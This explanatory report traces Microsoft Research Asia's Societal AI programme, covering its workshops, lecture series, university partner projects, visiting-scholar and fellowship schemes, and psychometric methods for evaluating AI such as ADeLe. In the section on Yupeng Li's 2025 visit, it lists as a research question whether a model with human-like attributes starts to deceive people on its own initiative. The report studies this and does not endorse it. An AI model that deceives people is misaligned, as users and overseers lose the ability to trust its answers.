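# Microsoft Research Asia's academic partnerships on Societal AI, in China and abroad

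## From a 2022 workshop to a shared research agenda

Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) has its main site in Beijing and others elsewhere in the region and in Vancouver. Societal AI is the laboratory's name for research that combines computer science and social science to study how well AI systems perform, what values they express, how safe they are and how they affect society. Much of this work depends on universities. Since October 2022, psychologists, sociologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia have taken part.

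The programme grew out of the Social Computing Group of Xing Xie, a computer scientist who has since become the laboratory's assistant managing director. Microsoft Research's blog post *Societal AI* traces it back nearly a decade, to the laboratory's work on recommendation systems, which choose the news or products a person sees. The staff found that these systems could repeatedly show people the same opinions and deepen divisions between groups. This led them to study privacy, fairness and transparency, which Microsoft includes under "responsible AI".

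Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, made these concerns more pressing. On Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2025), Xie linked the idea for the programme's white paper to the changes that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. ChatGPT can explain the programme's urgency, but it did not prompt the first workshop, which took place about five weeks before the release. The name "Societal AI" also came later. MSRA announced the first workshop and first lectures as "responsible AI", and the programme page, Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* (2023), dates from December 2023.

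A university can be connected to the programme through a funded project, a visit or internship, a co-authored paper, or an invited talk, and having one of these ties does not imply having another. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, has spoken at MSRA events since 2022 and written papers with its researchers, but the programme page lists no project under his name. Rui Guo, a law professor at Renmin University of China, has given a talk and led a listed project. Xie says in Microsoft Research's *Abstracts* that social scientists and AI researchers "speak different languages" and work at different speeds, and that the laboratory used workshops, joint projects, visits and jointly supervised interns to find common ground.

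### The workshop of October 2022

The first meeting took place online on 24 October 2022. In the announcement, Microsoft Research's *Responsible AI Workshop* (2022), the organisers explained why they were looking beyond computer science. They wanted sociologists to help them analyse how AI might stratify society and polarise opinion. Psychologists could explain why people need transparent models and how best to show them a model's inner workings. Scholars of media and communication knew how information spreads, which matters for any AI system that distributes it. The organisers also hoped that responsible AI would in turn help solve problems in those fields.

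Nine of the fourteen speakers came from outside Microsoft, from eight universities. Only three of the nine were computer scientists.

One of those three, Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argued that engineers like herself may help define the values a language model follows but should not have the final say. Cultures differ over ethics, and even where they agree on a principle they may disagree about how to apply it, so any definition of values has to stay open to change and draw on several disciplines. Fung therefore proposed that developers keep the definition of values in a module outside the language model and feed the chosen principles in with each task, so that different principles produce different outputs. She presented initial experiments of this kind. The design makes clear who writes the rules, but the model may not follow them, because training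 on a vast body of text has already given it leanings that the module would have to overcome.

Jonathan Zhu, a computational social scientist at City University of Hong Kong, was concerned with AI products already in use. He said researchers had discussed why AI should be responsible and how to make it so, but had mostly ignored how responsible deployed products were, or had relied on anecdotes. He wanted evaluations modelled on evidence-based medicine, with evaluators who collect evidence systematically, use proven methods and are completely independent of the product's development, its data and the staff responsible for it. This was a demanding standard for the programme that followed, because a test that Microsoft researchers design with a university can be rigorous but is not independent in this sense when it evaluates a Microsoft product.

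Evans in effect made a case for meetings of this kind. He argued that crowds are wise only when their members have different information and approaches. He used tens of millions of research papers and patents to show that surprising work is the best predictor of outsized success, and that it tends to appear when people from one field publish a solution for an audience in a distant one. Most AI systems imitate how people search for ideas. Evans proposed building systems that avoid approaches many people already pursue, and he illustrated the benefit with simulations. His evidence from papers and patents is correlational and concerns outsized successes. It is less informative about the average interdisciplinary project, which may well fail more often than a conventional one.

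Two other talks that pointed towards later work were in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits and checking that the tests measure what they are meant to. David Stillwell of the University of Cambridge had collected 694 video interviews, about 200 hours of recordings, and used them to predict the candidates' self-reported personality traits. He compared a model that used 1,710 verbal, facial and audio features with an explainable one limited to 653 features that people can readily understand. Fang Luo, a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, presented a game that measures creativity and had been tried out on 515 college students. Luo and one of Stillwell's Cambridge colleagues later became project partners in the programme.

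### Law and sociology in 2023

Guo had spoken in October about disability discrimination and the difficulty of achieving fairness in AI. Four months later, he and Xie chaired their own online meeting, Microsoft Research's *The Workshop on Legal and Ethical Governance Challenges Faced by Big Models* (2023). It was scheduled to run from 9 p.m. on 28 February to 1:40 a.m. the next day, Beijing time, which suited speakers in Geneva, Zürich and Boston (Microsoft Research, 2023).

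Generative models' use of other people's work was a problem for both the lawyers and the computer scientists there. Jacques de Werra of the University of Geneva began with the rule that AI-made content generally cannot qualify for copyright. The rule is hard to apply because it is often unclear whether a person or a machine made a text, so he considered a duty to disclose the use of AI. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich showed that models for language, code and images memorise large amounts of their training data. This matters for privacy because the data may be personal, and for copyright because a model that can reproduce a protected work has done more than learn from it. A closing panel with speakers from Harvard University and a disability organisation discussed misuse.

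MSRA held an online workshop on psychology and education in April and a closed-door meeting for sociologists on 16 May, Microsoft Research's *The Workshop on AI's impact on Society and Advancements in Technology* (2023). Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton University, gave the first keynote, on inequality. He argued that large populations have an advantage in producing technology because each advance builds on earlier ones and many people share it, and he expected China and the United States to pull further ahead of other countries in AI. In a lecture for MSRA in March 2025, he extended the argument to inequality within countries. He suggested, while acknowledging that this was speculation, that a "post-knowledge society" would follow, in which knowledge counts for less and personal relationships, social identity and soft skills count for more.

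In his keynote, Evans said that as scientific insight moves into machines, technological capacity grows faster than people's grasp of how it works. He concluded that researchers should treat AI as an alien kind of intelligence instead of an artificial human one. He also argued that a "logic of control", which keeps AI aligned with human wishes, needs a "logic of care" beside it, which means growing AI systems whose abilities and values complement those of people. He wanted many different AI systems, so that some could audit, regulate and balance others. But if people cannot see how the first system works, they need some other reason to trust the one that checks it, and variety helps only as long as the systems do not share the same faults.

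### The lecture series

Alongside the workshops MSRA invited scholars to lecture to its researchers. Microsoft Research lists sixteen lectures between 21 November 2022 and 4 July 2025.

| Field | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Computer science | Steven Euijong Whang, Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (November 2022); Pin-Yu Chen, IBM (December 2022); Masashi Sugiyama, University of Tokyo (January 2023); Diyi Yang, Stanford (July 2024); José Hernández-Orallo, Valencia and Cambridge (July 2024) |
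| Human-computer interaction | Shengdong Zhao, City University of Hong Kong (May 2025); Sherry Wu, Carnegie Mellon (July 2025) |
| Sociology | Jar-Der Luo, with the doctoral student Yuanyi Zhen, Tsinghua (November 2023); James Evans, Chicago (September 2024); Yu Xie, Princeton and Peking University (March 2025); Bernard Koch, Chicago (June 2025) |
| Law | Yong Lim and Sangchul Park, Seoul National University (a lecture each, May 2023) |
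| Political science | Tianguang Meng, Tsinghua (March 2023) |
| Communication | Xiaokun Wu, Renmin (March 2025) |
| Neuroscience | Xiaohong Wan, Beijing Normal University (November 2022) |

Nine of the sixteen lectures came from outside computing. Four of the main speakers worked only at universities in mainland China, and six, counting Yu Xie, were based in the United States. The programme page also lists six of the sixteen main speakers as project leaders. One of them, Whang, used his lecture to suggest topics he and MSRA might work on together.

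Some of the lecturers disagreed with prevailing views in their own fields. Park objected to laws that place the same full set of duties on every "high-risk" AI system, as the European Union's draft AI regulation and a Korean bill then did. He argued that different systems cause different harms, so self-driving cars need crash-data recorders and kill switches, while the law should focus on who gains and loses from decisions made by hiring software, and on liability for infringing content produced by generative models. His scheme works best when a system has a single use. It fits general-purpose language models badly, because the same model may write advertising copy and screen job applicants.

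Evans's lecture of 6 September 2024, on AI stand-ins for human subjects, dealt with a method that several of MSRA's partners were starting to use. Language models have read so much online text that they can reproduce the views and manner of speech of many social groups. A sociologist might therefore question a simulated population where she would once have recruited a real one, or let simulated people interact and watch what happens. Evans set out a method for doing this, and then nine characteristics of current models that stand in the way. The lecture's summary names four of them:

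- Atemporality. A model learns from texts of many different years and does not reliably speak from any one moment, which is a serious defect in a study of changing opinion.
- Social acceptability bias. Its answers lean towards what people approve of, so it is likely to understate prejudice and other views that respondents tend to hide.
- Response uniformity. Its answers vary less than those of real people. A simulated survey can get the average right and still miss the disagreement, which is often what the sociologist wanted to know.
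- Poverty of sensory experience. It knows heat, hunger or a crowded street only through what people have written about them.

He discussed promising remedies for each weakness. He also argued that researchers need a continuing programme to check how well simulations match people, because the models change so quickly. This seems right, since validating one model provides little evidence about its successor.

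Koch, then newly appointed at Chicago, spoke on 27 June 2025 about benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to score and compare AI models. He had been on a panel at the May 2023 workshop as a doctoral student. He argued that researchers in most sciences judge one another's work on several qualities at once, through peer review and citation, which he called "organic" evaluation. Drawing on interviews, archives and computational analysis covering 1956 to 2021, he described how AI, where organic evaluation had always been weak, came to rely on benchmarks that defined progress as accuracy on commercial tasks. Deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, did exceptionally well by that measure, and its success drew researchers away from alternatives that might have been easier to interpret or cheaper to run. Because deep-learning systems are hard to understand,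 experts found them hard to judge by other means, so the field became more dependent on benchmarks.

Koch calls the result an "epistemic monoculture". A defender of benchmarks could reply that deep learning won because it was better at things people wanted done, and that its scores reflected this. The historical record is not enough to separate the two explanations fully, because nobody knows what the neglected alternatives would have achieved with the same money and talent. The argument matters for Societal AI because building better tests of AI is one of the programme's main aims. A better benchmark would address Koch's complaint that the measures are too narrow, but not his complaint that the field relies on such measures to set its direction.

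### Comments from Beijing and the white paper

By autumn 2024, MSRA had a set of core questions to show its partners. It invited them to Beijing on 14 November for a one-day meeting, Microsoft Research's *2024 MSR Asia TAB Workshop* (2024). One stated goal was to gather "critical feedback" on those questions. The scheduled talks covered many of the topics in the later agenda.

The morning was about using language models in social science. Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University described simulated people as a way to run cheap, repeatable experiments, a more hopeful view than Evans had given two months earlier. The afternoon was about values and equity. Jacki O'Neill, who directs Microsoft's laboratory in Nairobi, reported that generative AI lacks knowledge about Africa as well as command of its languages, so translation alone would not close the gap. Stephan Sonnenberg and Yong Lim of Seoul National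 University presented their own human-rights framework and asked the audience to criticise it.

The last session covered government and regulation. Meng presented a randomised experiment in which automated decision-making raised people's trust in policymaking, though some people's more than others'. Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie University in Sydney returned to de Werra's question of disclosure and presented a survey of when the public wants to know that AI helped make something. Speakers from Seoul and Kyoto compared different countries' rules.

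The white paper followed in March 2025. Shi, Li and Xie (2025), in *Societal AI*, share the credit with the "Societal AI Team", and Microsoft published the work as a technical report. It is organised around ten questions. Six of them ask how to build and test AI systems:

- how to align them with diverse human values
- how to make them fair across cultures, regions and groups
- how to keep them safe and controllable as they become more autonomous
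- how people and AI can best work together
- how to evaluate AI on tasks that nobody foresaw
- how to make its decisions open to interpretation

Three more questions are about how AI will affect human thinking and creativity, work and business, and the methods of social science. The tenth is about how regulation should change. On the podcast, Xie described two kinds of question, those about AI's effects on society and those about how social science can help with technical problems such as alignment and safety. Most of the questions on the list are of the second kind, which suggests that the laboratory wanted social scientists' tools at least as much as their judgment of AI's effects.

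The extent of outsiders' influence on the agenda is hard to establish. All three named authors work for Microsoft. Xie said that the questions came from long discussions with social scientists and computer scientists. He credited philosophers with helping to frame human values in a form that researchers can test, and psychometrics specialists with helping on evaluation. Microsoft Research thanks the "researchers, collaborators, and reviewers" who contributed, without naming them. Microsoft's pages do not link any question to a particular scholar or record what changed after the Beijing meeting.

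In the best-known endorsement of the white paper, Evans called it "a critical first step" and said that robust oversight systems would be essential in future. His statement is on Microsoft's own programme page, next to one by Lidong Zhou, the laboratory's managing director, and the blog post describes Evans as a "research collaborator". Because he took part in the work, his praise is informed but is not an outside review. No independent scholar appears to have published a review, and beyond Microsoft's own pages the white paper seems to have drawn mainly summaries from vendors and bloggers.

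### The values challenge of 2026

Microsoft Research lists seven Societal AI events from October 2022 onwards. The latest, dated May 2026, was Microsoft Research's *Global AI Value Challenge* (2026), an open call for ethical dilemmas that ran online until 31 August. Entrants submitted a realistic problem in which values conflict, such as honesty and kindness, with an answer and a justification. MSRA planned to collect the best entries in a dataset for research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human values.

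Students, academics and practitioners anywhere could register with an organisational email address, but the competition's own site, Microsoft Research Asia's *Global AI Values Challenge*, describes it as "invitation-based" and mentions an eligibility review. An accepted entry earned 200 or 500 yuan, a certificate and credit as a contributor. The event page also mentioned a possible internship or research collaboration, but the competition site offered only priority in hearing about internships.

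In the first stage of review, AI models tried each dilemma. Only those they did not answer correctly went on to academic experts in fields such as psychology, philosophy and computer science. This procedure assumes that a dilemma has a correct answer, and the competition site refers to "universal values and morality", whereas the white paper's first question is about values that differ. A model can fail a dilemma because it reasons badly or because many thoughtful people would reject the entrant's answer. The first stage does not separate these cases, which leaves that delicate judgment to the experts. The answer to Fung's 2022 question about who defines the values therefore depends on who sat on the panel. Microsoft's pages on the challenge do not name the experts, the entrants or any partner university, or give any results.

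## Grants, visiting scholars and students since 2023

For the values challenge, outsiders were asked for one dilemma at a time. MSRA has used several schemes for longer collaborations with universities, and they differ in what Microsoft gets in return. Microsoft owns the results of a visiting scholar's research at the laboratory. It offered the universities of its two copyright fellows a gift and claimed no rights in the fellows' work. The programme page gives no terms for the partner projects, which involve the most universities.

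### The partner projects

Microsoft Research lists seven projects under ten lead investigators at eight universities.

| Investigator | University | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Fang Luo (psychology) and Luning Sun (psychometrics) | Beijing Normal University; University of Cambridge | Bringing together the assessment of human and AI abilities |
| Masashi Sugiyama (computer science) | University of Tokyo | Robust machine learning |
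| Tianguang Meng (political science) | Tsinghua University, Beijing | The occupational impact of language models in China |
| Rui Guo and Haijun Jin (law) | Renmin University of China, Beijing | Making language models comply better with legal requirements |
| JinYeong Bak (computer science) | Sungkyunkwan University, Suwon | Generating arguments that agree with human values |
| Yong Lim and Sangchul Park (law) | Seoul National University | Stereotypical bias in language models |
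| Steven Euijong Whang (computer science) | Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Daejeon | Privacy, fairness and robustness in responsible AI |

Seven of the ten investigators come from psychology, law or political science, but of their projects only Meng's is plainly about AI's effects on society. The other six projects concern ways to test, train or constrain AI models. The white paper also focuses more on the models than on their effects on society.

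Meng's project relates to the white paper's question about the future of work and is separate from his experiment on trust in automated decisions. He does not appear to have published a study from the project.

Two of the projects closely resemble lectures their leaders had already given at MSRA. Whang's lecture covered fairness, robustness and privacy, as does his project. Sugiyama's project has the same title as his lecture, which surveyed ways to train models on data that are incomplete, wrongly labelled or unlike the data the models will process in use. The identical title makes it hard to tell whether he and MSRA began new research or the entry refers to work he already had under way.

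Microsoft Research gives no sum, dates or contract terms for any of the seven, and does not say whether it contributed money, computing power or its researchers' time. The table therefore indicates whom the laboratory counts as a partner, but it is weak evidence of how much work they did together. Hernández-Orallo's project on predicting how AI models will perform has its own table.

Peking University and Fudan University do not appear in the programme page's tables of projects, visiting scholars and fellows. Their researchers may still have written papers with MSRA or interned there.

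### StarTrack visits

The StarTrack Scholars Program brings early-career faculty to Microsoft Research Asia for three months of full-time research. Applicants must have earned their doctorate within the past seven years, work at a university that already collaborates with Microsoft Research, and have recommendations from an expert in their field and from their own department. The laboratory encourages them to contact the researcher they hope to work with, and its committee reviews applications together with the collaborating researchers. This process favours people who already have some connection to the laboratory, which probably makes projects run more smoothly but gives sceptical outsiders less chance of a place.

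Microsoft Research Asia's *微软亚洲研究院铸星学者计划* (2024), a Chinese-language page that the laboratory has since updated, lists the conditions for visiting scholars in 2026. Every visitor takes part in a Microsoft research project and signs a confidentiality agreement. Visitors may not bring existing projects or intellectual property from their home university. They start a new project with a Microsoft researcher, and Microsoft owns the intellectual property in what they produce during the visit.

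MSRA offers visiting scholars computing power, tools, data and an allowance for daily work, meals, lodging and travel, though it does not state how much the allowance is. At the end of the visit, scholars submit a written report and give a talk inside the laboratory. They also get priority for MSRA's research grants.

Microsoft's ownership does not rule out publication. Fangzhao Wu, one of the four Microsoft researchers who host Societal AI visitors, tells applicants that he wants to publish joint work in high-quality journals. But the published conditions do not specify who decides when a visitor wants to publish a finding and Microsoft objects. This omission matters most for research that tests Microsoft's own products, where a StarTrack visitor would fall short of the independence that Jonathan Zhu called for in 2022.

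Societal AI, "Media Foundation" and sustainability were the programme's three main themes in 2024, according to Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft Research lists three scholars under Societal AI and gives their project titles but no results.

Xu Chen of Renmin University worked on simulating societies with human-like language models. In September of the same year, Evans described this method's weaknesses to MSRA's researchers.

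Weiran Huang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University proposed to evaluate language models by their matrix entropy. For a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, the entropy is −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ. It is low when most of the variation in the data lies along a few directions, and high when it is spread evenly over many. A researcher can calculate it from the numbers that represent a text inside a model, without an answer key. The researcher must then show that the entropy tracks an ability people care about, just as psychologists must establish the validity of any new test.

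Linus Huang, from the humanities at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was the only one of the three outside computing. His project on "dynamic value alignment" was about AI whose ethical behaviour adapts to its users. This approach reflects the white paper's point that values differ, but an assistant that adapts to everyone still needs some limits that no user can change, and choosing them is hard for the designer.

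#### Yupeng Li's visit in 2025

According to the programme's account of 2025, Yupeng Li, an assistant professor of interactive media at Hong Kong Baptist University, applied at the end of 2024, arrived in Beijing in May 2025 and stayed for nearly six months. Under the 2026 conditions, visits usually last three months, and visitors can ask for up to three more.

Li worked with Xie and Wu. As Microsoft Research Asia tells it, they agreed at the outset not to extend existing projects but to ask how people could come to trust large language models. They divided this into three questions:

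- How can researchers systematically detect and reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact?
- Does a model with human-like attributes change its values, or start to deceive people on its own initiative?
- Does an AI assistant stay reliable and safe over a long series of interactions, including extreme situations that involve children, ethics or public safety?

Li said they had avoided "superficial issues that the next large model might easily fix". He wanted problems that would still need human wisdom after another decade or two of progress. Hallucination fits this standard least well, because developers have strong commercial reasons to reduce it with every release. The other two questions fit better because they concern behaviour that may appear only in a particular role or after months of use. A developer could therefore improve a model's scores on short tests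 without learning much about either.

Much of the exchange during the visit was informal. Li recalled that a casual suggestion in the cafeteria or a corridor could overturn a month's assumptions in ten minutes, and he thought online collaboration could not replace such conversations. He also attended the group's meetings and the programme's lectures, and met scholars from Princeton, Chicago and Carnegie Mellon through the group.

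Li recommended one of his doctoral students as an intern to keep the work going, because a student can stay much longer than the few months Li thought possible for a professor. Weekly meetings, repeated experiments and discussions of papers continued after Li left, and the student was still at the laboratory when MSRA published its account. The arrangement gives the laboratory another researcher and the student a second set of advisers. MSRA gives no details of the student's pay, contract or rights in the research.

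This account is part of MSRA's call for applications for 2026, so it focuses on what went well. It includes no paper or finding from Li's visit. It is more useful as a description of how the collaborators worked than as evidence of what they achieved.

The other Societal AI visitor of 2025, Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University, spent three months in the same group and began a database of AI models' answers to individual test questions. He had previously been a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Montréal and had written a paper with Xiaoyuan Yi, one of his hosts. Xiao said that a project of this size might not have been chosen if only university resources had been available, and that teaching and administration rarely leave an academic three months to concentrate on one problem.

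#### The 2026 round

Microsoft Research Asia made Societal AI one of its six main themes for visiting scholars in 2026, alongside others such as medical research and spatial intelligence. The suggested topics are shortened versions of the white paper's ten questions, so the paper now influences what visitors propose.

Yi, one of the hosts, wants to know which value frameworks from the social sciences best support AI development, and how to align AI with the differing values of cultures, groups and individuals. Jianxun Lian, another host, wants to use social science to study human-like traits in AI, such as emotions, beliefs and the ability to infer what others think. He is also interested in the ways well-aligned AI could change social science.

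MSRA also advertises a wider choice of sites: Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver. A visitor's site depends on the research theme and where the host works. Visitors may work remotely for up to one of the three months if the committee approves and they arrange it before the visit starts. Applications closed on 15 December 2025, and visits can run until 31 January 2027.

### The copyright fellowship

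Microsoft Research ran the AI & Society Fellows programme across its laboratories for scholars and other experts, mostly from outside computer science. Wu and Xie led one of its research challenges, on copyright in language models' training data. According to Microsoft Research's *AI & Society Fellows* (2023), applicants had most of November 2023 to submit a statement of up to three pages, and the collaboration was to last from February 2024 to February 2025.

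The description of the challenge is frank about the grievance behind it. Internet users wrote most of the text that these models learn from, and they get no credit from the companies that train and own the models. Wu and Xie wanted help with four problems:

- how to define and prove infringement by a language model, including whether anyone can verify that a protected text was in its training data
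- how to make text on the public internet more resistant to infringement
- whether techniques such as watermarking, which hides a recognisable pattern in a text, could make infringement easier to detect
- whether the law should protect content that a model generates under human supervision, and how

The first and last continue the discussion that de Werra and Tramèr began at the February 2023 legal workshop. Wu and Xie suggested papers, open-source tools and datasets as possible results.

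Both fellows are legal scholars: Ryan Whalen of the University of Hong Kong and Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie University, who later spoke at the Beijing meeting. Microsoft set the award at US$45,000 for institutions in the United States and Canada and US$15,000 for those in the other regions it listed. Under these terms, the two fellows' universities, in Hong Kong and Sydney, would have received US$15,000 each.

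Microsoft made the payment as an unrestricted gift to the institution. It did not ask for detailed accounts or the return of unspent money, placed no intellectual-property restrictions on the fellows, and let them take money from other funders. Under StarTrack, by contrast, the visitor gets much more of the laboratory's time and equipment, and Microsoft keeps the intellectual property.

The fellows' independence matters because Microsoft sells products built on language models and has a commercial interest in how courts treat training data. The terms gave the fellows considerable freedom once they had the award, but the Microsoft researchers connected with each challenge reviewed the proposals, so the selection was not independent. The award was small for a year's collaboration and would have paid for some research assistance at most.

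Wu and Xie did not seek fellows from mainland China, and Microsoft Research gives no reason. Elsewhere in Societal AI, scholars at mainland universities lead or co-lead three of the seven partner projects, and two of the three StarTrack scholars of 2024 came from Beijing and Shanghai.

### The summer institute and joint doctorates

MSRA, Beijing Normal University and Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre held a summer institute on AI and the social sciences in Beijing from 30 June to 12 July 2024, giving students a way to encounter the programme without an internship. The institute was part of the Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science, a network of courses for researchers who study society with large datasets and computer models.

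SICSS offered about 50 places to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty. Tuition was free, but participants paid for their own travel and lodging. Up to ten could win a scholarship of 300 yuan a day for twelve days, or 3,600 yuan each. MSRA promised gifts and prizes. The organisers committed to releasing all teaching and research materials as open source, a much more open arrangement than StarTrack's. They did not publish how the three institutions divided the costs.

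The course covered both programming and psychological testing. SICSS's *Schedule & Materials* lists a day on language and multimodal models, followed by days on social media text, networks and psychometrics. Both lecturers on models came from Renmin University. One of them, Xiting Wang, was a senior researcher at MSRA in 2022, when she chaired the first talk of its lecture series.

The psychometrics day covered two methods that researchers have since applied to AI. Item response theory estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the person's ability and b the question's difficulty, so the probability is one half when the two are equal. Factor analysis is used to find a few underlying traits that explain why answers to different questions are correlated. Luning Sun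 taught it. Fang Luo, his partner in the joint assessment project, had opened the institute.

On 5 July the participants went to MSRA's headquarters for *MSR Asia Day for SICSS*. The speakers included Xie, Yi, Wu and Diyi Yang of Stanford University, on subjects from AI ethics to the future of AI in social science. The second week was mostly group research, with guest talks by Stillwell, Hernández-Orallo and Yong Li of Tsinghua University, and the groups presented their projects on the last day. The institute let several of MSRA's existing partners teach together and gave the laboratory two weeks with young social scientists who might later apply for a visit or an internship.

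FutureCIO's *NUS and Microsoft Research Asia partner to advance AI research* (2025) describes a much longer commitment by the laboratory, a five-year agreement with the National University of Singapore to jointly supervise doctoral students. The agreement combines the doctoral programmes of the university's School of Computing with Singapore's Industrial Postgraduate Programme, through which the Economic Development Board supports companies that help to train researchers.

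Societal AI is one of four research areas in the wider collaboration, alongside healthcare, spatial intelligence and data-intensive computing. FutureCIO's report does not link it specifically to the doctoral scheme, so the agreement alone does not show that any student is working on it. The report also does not say how many students there are, how costs are divided or who owns the students' research. Because the School of Computing provides the doctoral programmes, the scheme looks better suited to computer scientists who want to learn some social science than to sociologists or lawyers who want to study AI.

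## Work with Valencia and Cambridge on measuring AI abilities

On 11 April 2023, MSRA held a four-hour closed-door meeting for psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists, Microsoft Research's *Workshop on Understanding and Evaluating Big Models for Human Intelligence and Learning* (2023). Xing Xie and Xiting Wang of MSRA chaired it with Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University and Luning Sun of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre. Half of the meeting was about education and half about bringing the assessment of people and AI closer together. Six people on the programme wrote a paper together that year, and four of them also co-wrote an article published in *Nature* in April 2026.

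José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave the keynote on assessment. He argued that a "leaderboard culture" had left the field unable to predict what its systems would do. A model that averages 80% on a benchmark may still fail an easy question and solve a hard one, and neither result can be predicted from the average. The average is even less useful for predicting performance on tasks outside the benchmark, which users constantly give to general-purpose models.

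Hernández-Orallo reviewed more than two decades of attempts to measure AI with methods from psychology, such as grading questions by difficulty and inferring abilities from patterns of success. Many human tests are hard to apply to AI, partly because they compare a person with a population. AI has no stable population because new models replace old ones within months.

He returned to the subject in his July 2024 MSRA lecture, saying that researchers who evaluate AI belong to separate schools that misunderstand each other, and that few of them distinguish a model's capability from its performance on a particular test. He wanted them to ask "will it work for this operating condition?" instead of whether a model is accurate or safe in general.

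Microsoft Research lists him as the leader of a project with the same idea in its title, "Evaluation of Foundation Models as a Predictive Problem". Accelerating Foundation Models Research, Microsoft's grant programme for academic work on large AI models, probably funded the project. This is inferred from the *Nature* article, which does what the project's title describes and, according to Microsoft Research's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, is based on research the programme supported.

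### The case for psychometrics

In the workshop's first product, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argued that evaluators should measure "constructs", attributes that can't be observed directly but explain behaviour across many tasks. Six of the seven authors had chaired or spoken at the workshop: Wang, Hernández-Orallo, Sun, Luo, Xie and David Stillwell of Cambridge. The seven thanked the other eight speakers for comments. Hernández-Orallo reports on his website that the paper has since appeared in *Communications of the ACM*.

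Luo and Xie initiated the work, Wang and Liming Jiang wrote the early drafts, and Sun, Luo and Xie supervised. The acknowledgements list a research sponsorship from MSRA with the same title as Luo and Sun's partner project. MSRA therefore funded at least one of the seven partner projects, though the acknowledgements do not include the amount.

Spatial reasoning is one of the paper's examples of a construct. Someone who wants an AI system to drive a car should test its driving. Someone who wants to know whether it can find its way through a new place, recognise a rotated shape and draw plans for an engine would learn more from a good test of spatial reasoning. Wang and colleagues proposed three stages:

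- Identify the constructs, either by expert agreement or by looking for patterns in models' results.
- Write questions that depend on the chosen construct and as little as possible on anything else.
- Check that the test gives consistent results and that its scores predict something outside the test, such as users' satisfaction.

Most of their evidence that constructs predict later performance came from studies of people. For AI, they cited an analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks, in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained much of the variation. They overstated their case when they wrote that good scores on constructs such as clinical reasoning would allow a confident prediction about a medical assistant without tests on specific tasks. Their own third stage would first require evidence that those scores predict an AI system's medical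 work.

They were more cautious about giving models tests designed for people. Reversing the order of a questionnaire's items barely affects a person's answers but can substantially change a model's. Fast thinking goes with high ability in people, but small AI models are usually faster than large ones without being more capable. They also left open whether two versions of a model count as one test-taker or two.

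### ADeLe's eighteen scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) put much of this proposal into practice in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). In the March 2025 preprint, they applied it to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models. *Nature* published the article in April 2026. The project's public platform, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, has the same number of questions, tasks, benchmarks and scales as the preprint.

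ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales by how much of each ability it requires. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, modelling other people's minds and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of everyday matters and of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences. The last two cover other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to finish it. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

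Levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5, which also includes anything harder. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so nearly everyone should manage level 1, one person in a hundred level 3, and one in ten thousand level 5. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using the same rule for every scale is meant to make a 4 in logic comparable with a 4 in chemistry.

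Zhou and colleagues derived the rule from education statistics and judgement, and one of their examples fits it badly. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test might be level 4 for modelling minds. In this test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Most children can do this by about the age of five, so the share of people who pass is far higher than the one in a thousand that the rule implies for level 4.

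This raises a wider objection, which Wang and colleagues had anticipated, that scales from human psychology may not suit machines. Zhou and colleagues reply that their list also draws on research into animal cognition and AI, and that they left out human constructs such as working memory and processing speed because these reveal little about AI. The project's *ADELE technical blog* adds that all cognitive tasks may share a moderate number of foundational capabilities that appear to some degree in people, animals and machines, so researchers can define them in advance. This makes them more stable than factors extracted from models' results, which can change whenever researchers add new models to the sample.

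The reply works better for the choice of abilities than for the levels, since the rule for levels still depends on how many people could answer. A question may be hard for a language model for reasons that would not make it hard for a person. Whether the scales apply to machines therefore has to be tested, and the best evidence is how well they predict models' successes and failures.

### Levels assigned by a language model

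OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every question on every scale, 289,944 ratings in all, while people rated only a minority of the questions. For each rating, GPT-4o received the question and the scale's written guide, with three example questions for every level, then reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The study's human raters usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that speed, one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to do all the ratings.

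To check whether GPT-4o's ratings were wrong or idiosyncratic, five of the authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. They compared the result with GPT-4o's ratings on an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when ratings vary as much as random ones. The average was 0.86, and the lowest, for applied science, was 0.75. Researchers usually treat 0.7 as good agreement. Before their discussion, the five people's agreement with one another was slightly lower, at 0.83.

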